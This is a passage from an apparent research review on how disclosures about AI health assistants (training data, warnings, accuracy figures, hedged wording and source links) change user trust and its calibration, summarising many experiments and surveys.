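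Shi, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Tweaking the Messages and Approaching the Glass Box*, came closest to testing a disclosure in a counseling app. They had 374 US adults chat with Sai, a chatbot that offered information about mental well-being. One group read that health professionals had collected and analysed Sai's information and installed it in advance. The other read that Sai used machine learning to find and analyse information by itself from sources such as professionals' online talks and blogs. Sai then gave both groups much the same scripted advice about depression and encouraged them to turn to friends and family.

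People who read the description crediting professionals trusted Sai slightly more than people who read the one mentioning machine learning, at 8.33 out of 10 compared with 7.97. Which description they read accounted for about 1.3% of the variation in trust. Because every participant read one of the two, it is unclear whether crediting professionals raised trust or mentioning machine learning lowered it.

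Shi and colleagues also report that the extra trust improved people's attitudes towards seeking help. They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the description's effect on attitudes came through trust, and put it at 0.10 points on a seven-point scale. But the overall difference in attitudes between the two groups was 0.27 points, with a margin of error from -0.07 to 0.61, so the experiment did not establish that the description changed attitudes. The researchers also could not assign trust at random, as they did the descriptions, so people who already valued talking to family may have trusted a chatbot because it recommended doing so.

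A smaller result may matter more for safety. Participants got messages about either their own possible symptoms or those of someone they knew. Among people without signs of depression who had read about machine learning, the messages about someone else caused less irritation. The researchers found no such gap among people who had read about the professionals. They suggest that people who trusted Sai less had to examine its messages more closely. If that is right, a reassuring description could lead people to read the advice less carefully.

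### Good annotation and bad results

An AI system can perform poorly despite a favourable fact about its training. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested how people react when they see both. They introduced 430 people to Emotion Reader, which supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces. Each participant saw a sample of the training photographs, with either all the labels correct or half of them wrong. Some participants then saw the system classify four faces. In the biased version, it got both White faces right and both Black faces wrong.

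People who saw the correct annotations rated the training data 3.15 points more credible on a seven-point scale, and people who found the data credible trusted the system more. According to the paper's abstract, this no longer held when the system showed bias. The full results are less reassuring, because bias cancelled the gain in trust for only one of the three kinds of trust the researchers measured.

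That one was cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable. Credible training data was still associated with more affective trust, a feeling of emotional connection, and more behavioural trust, a willingness to act on the system's output. Among people who had seen the biased results, in which the system misread every Black face, good annotation still raised behavioural trust by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points. Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have attributed two errors to chance, and they warn that this could lead to overreliance.

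Participants could see for themselves whether an annotation matched a smiling face, but a patient looking at annotated answers about warfarin would have to take the developer's word for their quality.

The experiment also varied who did the annotation. Some participants watched a video of a crowd worker doing it, and others annotated a few faces themselves. This made no difference to how credible they found the data. But Chen and Sundar point out that the difference between perfect and half-wrong annotation was so obvious that other factors may have had little effect. Patients may still care whether physicians or crowd workers rated an assistant's answers.

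### Representative data, biased data and silence

Neither of these experiments included people who learned nothing about training. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison in a survey of 3,000 US adults. Respondents imagined visiting a medical facility where an AI model would diagnose their rash from a photograph. They chose between two versions of the visit six times, with different details each time.

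One of those details was about the AI's training data. Respondents read that the data were representative of the US population, that they were "disproportionately white, male, and wealthy", or that respondents had received no information about them. The other details covered the AI's performance, whether a clinician was present, and who had approved or certified the AI. The researchers could estimate how much each detail changed the chance that someone would choose a visit.

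| Detail of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
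| Representative training data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No such certification | +11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No such certification | +7.8 points |
| Mostly white, male and wealthy training data | No information about the data | No significant change |

Representative data mattered about as much as FDA approval and much less than strong performance. Ratings of trust in the diagnosis followed nearly the same pattern as the choices.

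The last row is the most surprising, given how much skin colour can matter in diagnosing a rash. Perhaps respondents assumed the worst when they were told nothing, so the bad news made little difference. Perhaps many did not see why the makeup of the data would affect a diagnosis. Opposite reactions may also have cancelled out in the average, with some white men taking the description as good news for them. But men and women had similar preferences, which is some evidence against that explanation.

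The result is mildly encouraging for companies, since one with unrepresentative data would lose nothing, on average, by admitting it instead of staying silent. It is less encouraging for patients, because a fact that should have made some of them more cautious apparently did not.

People may also give little weight to technical facts that predict errors. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* describes two experiments with prototype labels for an AI device in cardiology. Oversight by a health professional, regulatory approval, high performance and the AI's added value did most to raise trust and willingness to use the device. Participants cared less about external validation, which generally means testing the device on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. This testing matters because a model that does well at the hospital that built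 it can do badly elsewhere.

### The "AI nurse"

If people assume that medical training makes an assistant better at medicine, they should trust a "medical" assistant more than a general one. Landrum and colleagues tested this in July 2025 with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional person asked about eggs and cholesterol, chest discomfort, or freezing her eggs. The advice came from a registered nurse, from an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT, which the researchers described as not purpose-built for clinical use.

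In the cholesterol and chest scenarios, people rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. The difference between the two AIs could be due to chance. This counts against the worry that people will take "trained on medical data" as proof of good performance, at least when that is all they learn about the training.

However, each participant saw only one of the three sources. Someone who could choose between the AI nurse and ChatGPT might have preferred the specialist. ChatGPT may also have benefited from being familiar, as Landrum and colleagues suggest.

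People who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). They did not rate ChatGPT any higher. Earlier research links this kind of scepticism to delaying or avoiding visits to a doctor, so the people drawn to a medical-sounding description may be the least likely to check the advice with a professional.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as getting emergency care for chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely in that person's case. Participants rated the surprising advice 0.34 points less credible, and the gap was wider for chest discomfort than for cholesterol. Even a very well-trained assistant could therefore lose a user's trust by giving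 accurate advice that seems wrong to her.

### Longer explanations

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, gave people much more information about training than the single phrase that came with the AI nurse. They adapted the datasheets of Gebru and colleagues into plain questions and answers for non-specialists, with a section on problems the data might have.

They first interviewed 17 people, mostly from outside machine learning. All of them liked the idea, and 16 thought such explanations could affect their trust. Nine had not known that machine learning could be unfair, and one participant reasoned that a computer program should be fair because computers are accurate. In a second study, 27 people looked at explanations for four imagined systems. They said the explanations helped them think about the training, affected their trust, and mattered most for high-stakes systems.

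Both studies show what people believe would affect them, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between people who were given an explanation and people who weren't. But they suggest that non-specialists will take an interest in training data if the writing is clear. One of the two machine-learning experts in the first study was less sure, and suggested leaving out the section on problems with the data because it would prompt complaints, but that is the section a patient most needs.

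*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a later study with 32 participants, compared short explanations with detailed ones. People who read the detailed versions said they trusted the systems more, found them fairer and understood them better. They also reported more mental effort but still preferred the detail. Hiding the detail until people asked for it did not make the task easier, though they felt they had learned more.

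These results are not a clear case for telling users everything. In a position paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) give reasons for caution about their own results. Participants felt they understood more, but they may have understood less than they thought. The researchers had tried to measure real understanding by asking people to name each system's strengths and weaknesses, but the answers were hard to score because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. Some also read only parts of the detailed explanations, possibly the parts that fitted their first impression. Short explanations sometimes left people doubtful, which might have been the better outcome if the doubt was justified.

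Anik and Bunt recommend that an explanation include its limits and a next step for people to take. For an assistant that answers questions about medicines, the explanation might read: "This page describes our training data. You cannot use it to check whether an answer is right. Ask a pharmacist before you change a dose."

### A warning about unknown sources

In an October 2023 experiment, researchers in Germany asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles. The participants read a conversation with a chatbot called ChatAI. About half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality.

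The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found ChatAI or how credible they found its answers. It slightly lowered their view of its objectivity, but by less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

The results barely changed when the researchers left out the 55% of participants who failed a check on whether they remembered the disclaimer, so people ignoring it probably doesn't explain the results. The wording may have been too general to act on. With a warning that the chatbot often gets children's doses wrong, a parent would know which answers to check, whereas "unknown sources" applies equally to every answer. The topic was also fairly low-risk, and participants may have had no reason to doubt what they read.

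People's attitudes were much more closely related to their trust than the disclaimer was. The effect size was 0.55 for attitude towards chatbots and 0.07 for the disclaimer. It was 0.28 both for how often people used chatbots and for what they thought of nanoparticles in sunscreen. These are correlations, and the researchers asked about attitudes after people had read the conversation, so a good impression of ChatAI may have improved some people's opinion of chatbots in general. Even so, a sentence about data is unlikely to affect trust more than months of using an assistant.

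### Saying only that AI was involved

Several experiments have tested the effect of a clinic telling patients that AI helped write a message, without saying how the AI was trained. This disclosure tends to lower trust a little.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Everyone read the same answers to questions about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers attributed the answers to a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI, but ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had edited it.

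People found the answers less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI had been involved, though just as easy to understand. In the second experiment they were also less willing to follow the advice. They rated answers they thought came from a physician and AI together about the same as those they thought came from AI alone.

Mentioning AI can also lower trust in a doctor. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a physician whose description either mentioned using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or did not mention AI. Any mention of AI lowered ratings of the physician's competence and trustworthiness and made people less willing to make an appointment, even when the physician used AI only for administrative work. Doctors who want to keep patients therefore have a reason not to say that they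 use AI.

People may still prefer what the AI writes. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke's health system. They read replies to imagined messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, and the researchers varied the stated author independently of the real one.

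On a five-point scale, members were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with clinicians' replies, and the AI's tended to be longer and more detailed. But they were 0.13 points less satisfied with a reply when they believed AI had written it than when they believed their clinician had, regardless of how serious the topic was. Disclosure reduced satisfaction only slightly in practice, as 78% were satisfied with replies described as the AI's, compared with 82% for those described as the clinician's and 81% when no author was named.

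When the researchers asked members to rank five ways of disclosing the AI, a third put "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" first, more than chose any other. That sentence would be accurate if the doctor wrote the message and software corrected it, but misleading if the AI wrote the message and the doctor sent it. A clinic that chose its wording by popularity could tell patients less than they need to know.

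Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, found the same split between text and label. In an online survey of 142 people, participants trusted health information more when a language model had written it, and also when it was labeled as written by a human professional. The type of information (general, symptoms or treatments) made no difference. A laboratory study with 40 people supported these findings. Participants did not know that some labels were false, so a company that put a professional's name on AI-written text could gain trust from both the text and the label.

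The texts in these experiments were generally sound. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a German experiment on nutrition advice, used only high-quality information to avoid spreading errors, and notes that its results apply only to such information. It suggests that an AI label might affect trust more when the text is poor.

### How well the pattern holds

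These experiments are weaker evidence than they look for a contrast between good news about training, which seems to raise trust, and vague warnings, which seem to have little effect.

The effects in the studies of Sai and ChatAI were not very different in size, although the favourable description of Sai had a statistically significant effect and the warning about ChatAI did not. The descriptions of Sai changed trust by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary), and the warning about ChatAI changed it by a little over 0.1. With a few hundred people in each experiment, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The risk warnings that Zhou and colleagues tested did lower trust, so warnings can have an effect.

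The survey about rashes is the best evidence that people respond more to good news than to bad, because it compared both with saying nothing. But it also made the training data unusually prominent by showing two visits side by side, with the same six details for each. That format might explain why the presence of a clinician mattered so much in the survey, while adding a physician to the AI did not increase trust in the experiments by Reis and colleagues. Someone who opens Wren sees one app and one description, which is closer to how people saw the AI nurse, whose medical training made no difference to its ratings.

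Many participants also paid more attention than ordinary users would. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not say whether the advice came from a nurse, the AI nurse or ChatGPT, and Reis and colleagues did much the same in their second experiment. A real patient might never notice the disclosure, so its effects in everyday use could be smaller than these experiments suggest.

None of the increases in trust shows that the AI deserved more trust. Sai's advice was much the same whichever description people read. Emotion Reader did not exist, and Chen and Sundar told participants afterwards that no AI had classified the faces. Suppose two counseling apps run on the same model and only one advertises that "licensed therapists helped train our assistant". The claim would be equally true of both, but the app that advertised it might gain trust without being better. ChatAI's information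 about sunscreen was correct, so a more effective warning about ChatAI would have made people doubt good advice.

### From ratings to behaviour

Most of these results come from people reacting to prepared text. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots and cybersecurity policy, makes the same criticism of earlier research on trust in AI, saying that most of it relied on people's past experience or on preset answers. Sai followed a script, and the medical answers in the two experiments that used ChatGPT came from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Someone who has asked a 2026 assistant about her medicines for months may react differently to a sentence about its training.

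Few of the participants were patients making a real decision. Most members of Duke's committee had been patients there, but they volunteered to give feedback and judged imagined messages. To avoid causing harm, Shi and colleagues excluded people with a diagnosis of depression and those who had sought professional help for it in the past year. The precaution was reasonable, but it means the results may not apply to the people most likely to need such a chatbot.

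People's behavior may also differ from the trust they report. In their second experiment, Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Of those who thought a physician had written it, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those who thought an AI had written it and 22.9% of those who thought a physician had written it with AI. None of these differences was significant, even though participants had said they were less willing to follow advice that involved AI.

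This could mean that the label changed opinions without changing behaviour. But each group had only 410 people, so the true effect of naming an AI could be anything from a drop of about six percentage points to a rise of nearly five in the share who saved the link. A six-point drop would mean that almost a third of those who would have saved the link no longer did. Saving a link is also very different from taking a pill. A clinic could learn more by showing a true sentence about training to a random half of its patients and counting how many in each half called a pharmacist before changing a dose.

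## Which disclosures make trust more accurate?

A clinic could count calls to a pharmacist to learn whether a sentence about the assistant's training changed what patients did. But to learn whether patients called about the answers that were wrong, it would have to compare their trust with the assistant's accuracy.

Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of questions about doses and 60% of questions about drug interactions. A patient expects it to be right 80% of the time on both. Her trust is 10 points too low on doses and 20 points too high on interactions, so the average gap is 15 points. The table shows how two disclosures might change that gap.

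| What the patient reads | Trust on doses (90% right) | Trust on interactions (60% right) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 15 points |
| A general warning | 65% | 65% | 15 points |
| A figure for each kind of question | 88% | 65% | 3.5 points |

The general warning lowers her trust by 15 points but doesn't change the average gap between her trust and the assistant's accuracy. Her trust is now 25 points too low for doses and 5 points too high for interactions. A clinic might still prefer this, since a missed interaction can put someone in hospital, while an unnecessary call to a pharmacist takes ten minutes. But only the separate figures for doses and interactions bring her trust close to the assistant's accuracy on both.

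Even then, her results would depend on which answers she followed. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), if an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow 66.7% of its recommendations, their final decisions could be right anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the time. So a disclosure is more useful if it also helps people choose which answers to check.

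### General warnings

The most common disclosure is a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 medical students. The students read three ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had rejected. They changed their minds 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

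This doesn't prove the warning is useless. The margin of error is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. The students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people usually give an adviser in such experiments, so the warning had little trust to reduce. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, the experiment also could not show whether the warning helped anyone resist bad advice.

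A broader review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), similarly found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but had the weakest and most mixed effects of those reviewed. In one experiment it describes, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false statements, a weakness shared by the general warning in the table.

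Medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers have become rare. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that put 500 health questions to models from about 15 companies. About 1% of the 2025 models' outputs included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, not counting answers that simply advised seeing a doctor. Given the evidence on generic warnings, this decline may matter less than it seems.

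### Warnings with examples

A longer warning can change people's attitudes. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window. The other four first read a series of cards about the risks of language models:

- general risks
- risks specific to health
- general risks, with an explanation of how language models work
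- health risks, with the same kind of explanation

Each risk card had a short description, an example health conversation, and an account of what was wrong with the AI's reply. The explanations covered topics such as how a model generates text by probability and why its sources are hard to trace. Everyone then viewed the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions about their trust in AI for health information.

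People who read any of the cards rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for people who saw only the generic disclaimer. The difference is a little under half a standard deviation (d = -0.45). Health-specific cards lowered trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than general ones did.

Explaining how language models work had no significant effect on trust (p = .071). The estimated effect was a small further fall, and a second statistical test just reached significance, so there may be a real effect that the experiment was too small to establish. These explanations were the closest the experiment came to a disclosure about training, and they did not make people more confident about when to rely on an AI.

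The risk cards didn't either. People who read them rated that confidence at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many wrote that they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. The examples did help some recognise problems. One participant had thought some of the replies were fine until they read on the cards what was wrong with them.

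Participants also reported how comfortable they would be using a language model or an ordinary web search for five kinds of task. The cards shifted preferences away from the model and toward web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition or impairment, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. The shift for therapeutic support was 0.25 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance (p = .055). Preferences did not clearly change for healthy living or companionship, and participants preferred the model for companionship whichever cards they had read.

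The researchers analysed each task separately and did not test whether the shifts differed between tasks, so it is unclear whether people applied the warnings where factual errors matter most, which would be a step towards calibration. The plausible range for medical questions, 0.08 to 0.50 standard deviations away from the model, overlaps considerably with the range for companionship, 0.26 away from the model to 0.14 towards it.

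Among people who saw only the generic disclaimer, those who did worst on a two-question test of AI literacy trusted AI the most and were the most confident about when to use it. The cards brought their trust closer to that of people who did well on the test. With the cards, only people with more knowledge became more confident about when to rely on AI, and people who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. These results come from exploratory analyses and need repeating.

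Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cards could correct misplaced trust. This is plausible, but they measured attitudes and did not compare anyone's trust with an assistant's accuracy. Their argument assumes that the more knowledgeable participants had roughly the right level of trust. That is a reasonable guess, but no professional had checked the five scripted answers, so nobody knows whether 2.73 was closer to the right level than 3.13. People who read the cards had also just spent several minutes rating how important AI's failures were, and some may have reported lower trust because they thought the researchers expected it.

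### Describing a tool's limits before people use it

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) compared trust with accuracy in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 UK adults the results of a real AI tool that judges whether a photograph of a skin lesion shows melanoma. Each participant looked at 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimators earned a bonus.

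Before starting, they received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the tool was confident
- two examples in which it was not confident
- one example of each
- one example of each, with a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot

The first four introductions had similar effects, and it made no difference whether the examples showed the tool at its best or at its least certain. The demonstration of limits changed calibration compared with seeing no examples, but not consistently. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the tool's performance. The difference was significant on three measures for trust in individual predictions and on four for estimates of accuracy. After they adjusted for differences between participants, there was no significant effect on the calibration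 of overall trust in the tool.

The researchers also divided the cases into five sets, and the tool did better on some than on others. The set a person saw explained 30.6% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, compared with 3.2% for the introduction. For overall trust, the figures were 12.4% and 1.5%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than the information they receive beforehand.

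That may be true, but these percentages exaggerate how much people learned from the cases. If everyone trusted the tool at 70% regardless of what they saw, a person whose tool was right on 70% of her cases would be perfectly calibrated, and a person whose tool was right on 50% would be 20 points off. The set of cases would explain the whole difference, even though neither person had learned anything. The trust ratings avoid this problem, and the contrast nearly disappears when they are used instead. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust, and the introduction explained another 5.4%.

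Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which may be because participants never learned which predictions were right. Patients often don't find out whether an assistant was right either. For example, someone who takes the dose it recommends and feels fine still doesn't know whether the dose was correct.

Much more preparation may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six invented cases, with the option of using ChatGPT. Those given a version with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those given one without. Since every physician took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, only that bad advice still impaired their reasoning afterwards. A patient who has read one screen of warnings is unlikely to do better.

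### Accuracy figures

A company could state how often its assistant is right. Ventura and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, the accuracy people observed often influenced their trust and reliance more than the accuracy they were told, although early information could also anchor their expectations. A stated figure may influence patients for longer if they rarely find out whether an answer was right, so it is more important that the figure is correct and describes the right thing.

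A test score for the model alone can mislead. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 people who had to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. The language models were of a kind that gets nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But according to Blanchard and colleagues' summary of the results, people who used the models did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual sources.

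According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), about half of the mistakes seemed to happen because people left out relevant information. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had retired the model tested and that its current models answer health questions much better. They may also be better at asking for missing details, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. A company that publishes an accuracy figure should still say whether it comes from exam questions or from ordinary people describing their own symptoms.

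An overall figure has the same weakness as a general warning, because it applies equally to every answer. The closest test of separate figures for different tasks comes from outside health. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone. Others had an AI's help and were told it was 90% accurate. A third group got the same help and overall figure, plus a note on 10 of the 30 items about that type of item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

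The notes were roughly true. The researchers had arranged the supposed AI's answers in advance so that it was right on 95% of the ordinary items but only 40% of one difficult type and 20% of another. Overall, it was right on about 73% of items, well below the stated 90%.

People who saw the notes did better than people who worked alone at spotting fake reviews and identifying birds, but not at classifying satellite images. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any of the three tasks than that of people who had the AI without the notes. This second comparison matters most for disclosure, but each group had only about 25 people, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

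The notes clearly helped on one task, telling apart two similar woodpeckers. The AI was usually wrong on this task, and people who had it without notes did worse than people who had no AI. The notes removed this harm. They had no such effect on difficult hotel reviews, perhaps because people who worked alone judged only 56% of reviews correctly. Someone who knows that the AI is probably wrong still needs a better way to find the answer. People could look at the woodpeckers again, but most patients cannot work out a drug interaction themselves, so a low accuracy figure should come with advice about whom to ask.

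The notes also did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI. A researcher who had measured only general trust, as most of the experiments on training data did, would have missed the improvement with the woodpeckers.

### Uncertainty shown with each answer

An assistant could also show how sure it is of each reply. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". If an assistant hedged mainly when it was wrong, such phrases could make people's trust much more accurate. If it hedged at random, people would reject good answers, and if it always sounded sure, they would accept bad ones.

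Some evidence suggests that hedging helps with medical questions. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, 404 people answered medical questions with or without a fictional AI search engine. When the AI used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less, had less confidence in it and got more answers right. However, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that in the same experiment, people with access to the AI checked facts less and did worse than people without it. Hedging reduced the harm from an AI that was sometimes wrong, but that isn't evidence that people were better off with the AI.

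More detailed displays of uncertainty have been disappointing. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words with the highest model uncertainty.

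None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Perhaps people saw that most of the text was unshaded and assumed it was reliable. People checked less when they saw a score for each step. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of an outside source.

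The scores came from a small older model, GPT-4o mini, and Villavicencio and colleagues point out that such models are often confident even when they are wrong. A more accurate score might have helped more. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. But a developer would need to test whether its assistant's low confidence scores predict errors on health questions before showing them to patients.

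### Links to sources

Links let people check an answer without relying on the assistant's own assessment of its accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports one of the best tests of links. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with an AI's answers. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

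| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links without explanations raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, as better calibration should. A general warning would probably lower both.

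Even with links, people still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. They clicked on a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, and some reacted to the links without opening them. Several participants said that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. Judging answers this way worked reasonably well in this experiment because all the links were real and relevant and their content tended to be accurate, but it would work badly with an assistant that attached irrelevant pages or invented references. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that people tend to trust answers with references even when the sources are fabricated or irrelevant.

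People may not check much more when the subject is health. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people read an AI conversation about coffee and heart health that contained one false statement and links to pages with the correct information. Two-thirds clicked none of the links. People opened the source pages more often when the assistant had a friendly style than a scientific one, but they were no better at answering questions afterwards. Four people opened source pages more than 20 times each, which could easily distort the result in such a small group.

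A drug leaflet may be many pages long, but a patient could check a link to the sentence about ibuprofen in seconds. The assistant could also quote that sentence beside its answer, although the patient would then have to trust that it had quoted the right one.

### People who already depend on AI

Even a perfect source helps only readers who compare it with the AI's answer. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, made this comparison easy. In two experiments, with 338 students and 563 online workers, they placed a hospital's original discharge instructions next to an AI-written version that was either faithful or contained several altered medical details. Participants then rated how much they trusted the AI's version.

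People trusted the faithful version more on average, but the difference was smaller among those who depended more on AI, as measured by statements about their habits. In the second experiment, someone with average dependency rated the faithful version only 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale, even though the original text was beside it. The estimated difference disappears for someone less than half a point above average on the dependency scale. Bolding the important passages did not help in either experiment, even though the second had twice as many errors to find.

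The researchers measured dependency rather than assigning it, so it may not be why people missed errors. People who read less carefully might both use AI more and miss more errors. In the first experiment, the questions about trust and dependency also overlapped so much that they may have measured nearly the same thing. But if the pattern holds, the people who consult an assistant most often are the least likely to benefit from a disclosure that relies on them to check the answers. For these users, improving the assistant or having a clinician review risky answers may help more than any label.

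### At the start or beside the answer?

None of these experiments gave people the same information at different times, so they can't isolate the effect of timing. Showing a disclosure beside the answer is not enough to make it work, since the generic warning to medical students appeared with the advice and changed nothing. But the most promising results came from links, hedged wording and the notes about woodpeckers, which all appeared when people had to make a decision.

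One practical reason to expect this is that a woman might sign up for an assistant in January to ask about sleep and use it in June to ask about warfarin. By then she may have forgotten a notice about drug interactions that seemed irrelevant when she read it. Zhou and colleagues measured trust soon after people read the cards, and they don't know whether the effect would last. They also cite research in which certification raised people's trust in an AI before they used it but made them less vigilant. Any badge on a sign-up page could have the same effect.

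Information at the start still helps people decide things before they type anything, such as whether to use the assistant for a particular problem or share a diagnosis with it. But people learn to ignore constant notices. Cabrera et al. therefore recommend that descriptions of an AI's weaknesses be short, suggest what to do, and cover only common or serious problems. A health assistant that followed this advice might show no notice when it explained a medical term. If someone asked about combining two medicines, it might show: "This assistant gets about four in ten questions like this wrong. Check with a pharmacist before you take these together."

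To show that notice, the assistant would have to recognise the kind of question correctly, and someone would need to have measured the error rate for that kind. A clinic could estimate the rate by sorting a large enough set of its pharmacist's test questions by topic.

The evidence is strongest for links to real sources and first-person hedging. Each was tested in an experiment with several hundred participants and helped people deal better with wrong answers. Only the hedging experiment used medical questions, and neither involved patients making decisions about their own care. The case for separate accuracy figures is supported more by arithmetic than by experiments, since Cabrera et al. found only partial benefits and did not study health. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content to see whether people examined riskier answers more closely, so nobody has yet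 directly tested the comparison between doses and interactions. There is good evidence that health-specific warnings given in advance lower trust, but not that they make it more accurate.

Disclosures about training are the least tested. Most of these facts, such as who rated the replies or how many physicians took part, are the same for every answer, so they don't help a patient decide which answer to check. The knowledge cutoff is an exception because it matters much more for some questions than others. If someone asked about a medicine, an assistant could add, "My training data end in June 2026, and I have not searched for newer safety warnings." A clinic could test this disclosure by checking whether patients then looked up the answers that had gone out of date.

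## What does informed-consent research say users can take in?

Medical researchers have been testing consent forms since at least 1969, and a clinic that tested a notice about an assistant's knowledge cutoff would be doing the same on a small scale. Informed consent is a person's agreement to receive a treatment or take part in a study after learning what it involves, its risks and the alternatives. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists five conditions for it: the person must be free to refuse, be capable of deciding, receive the relevant information, understand it, and make a decision. A company that publishes a notice meets at most the third condition.

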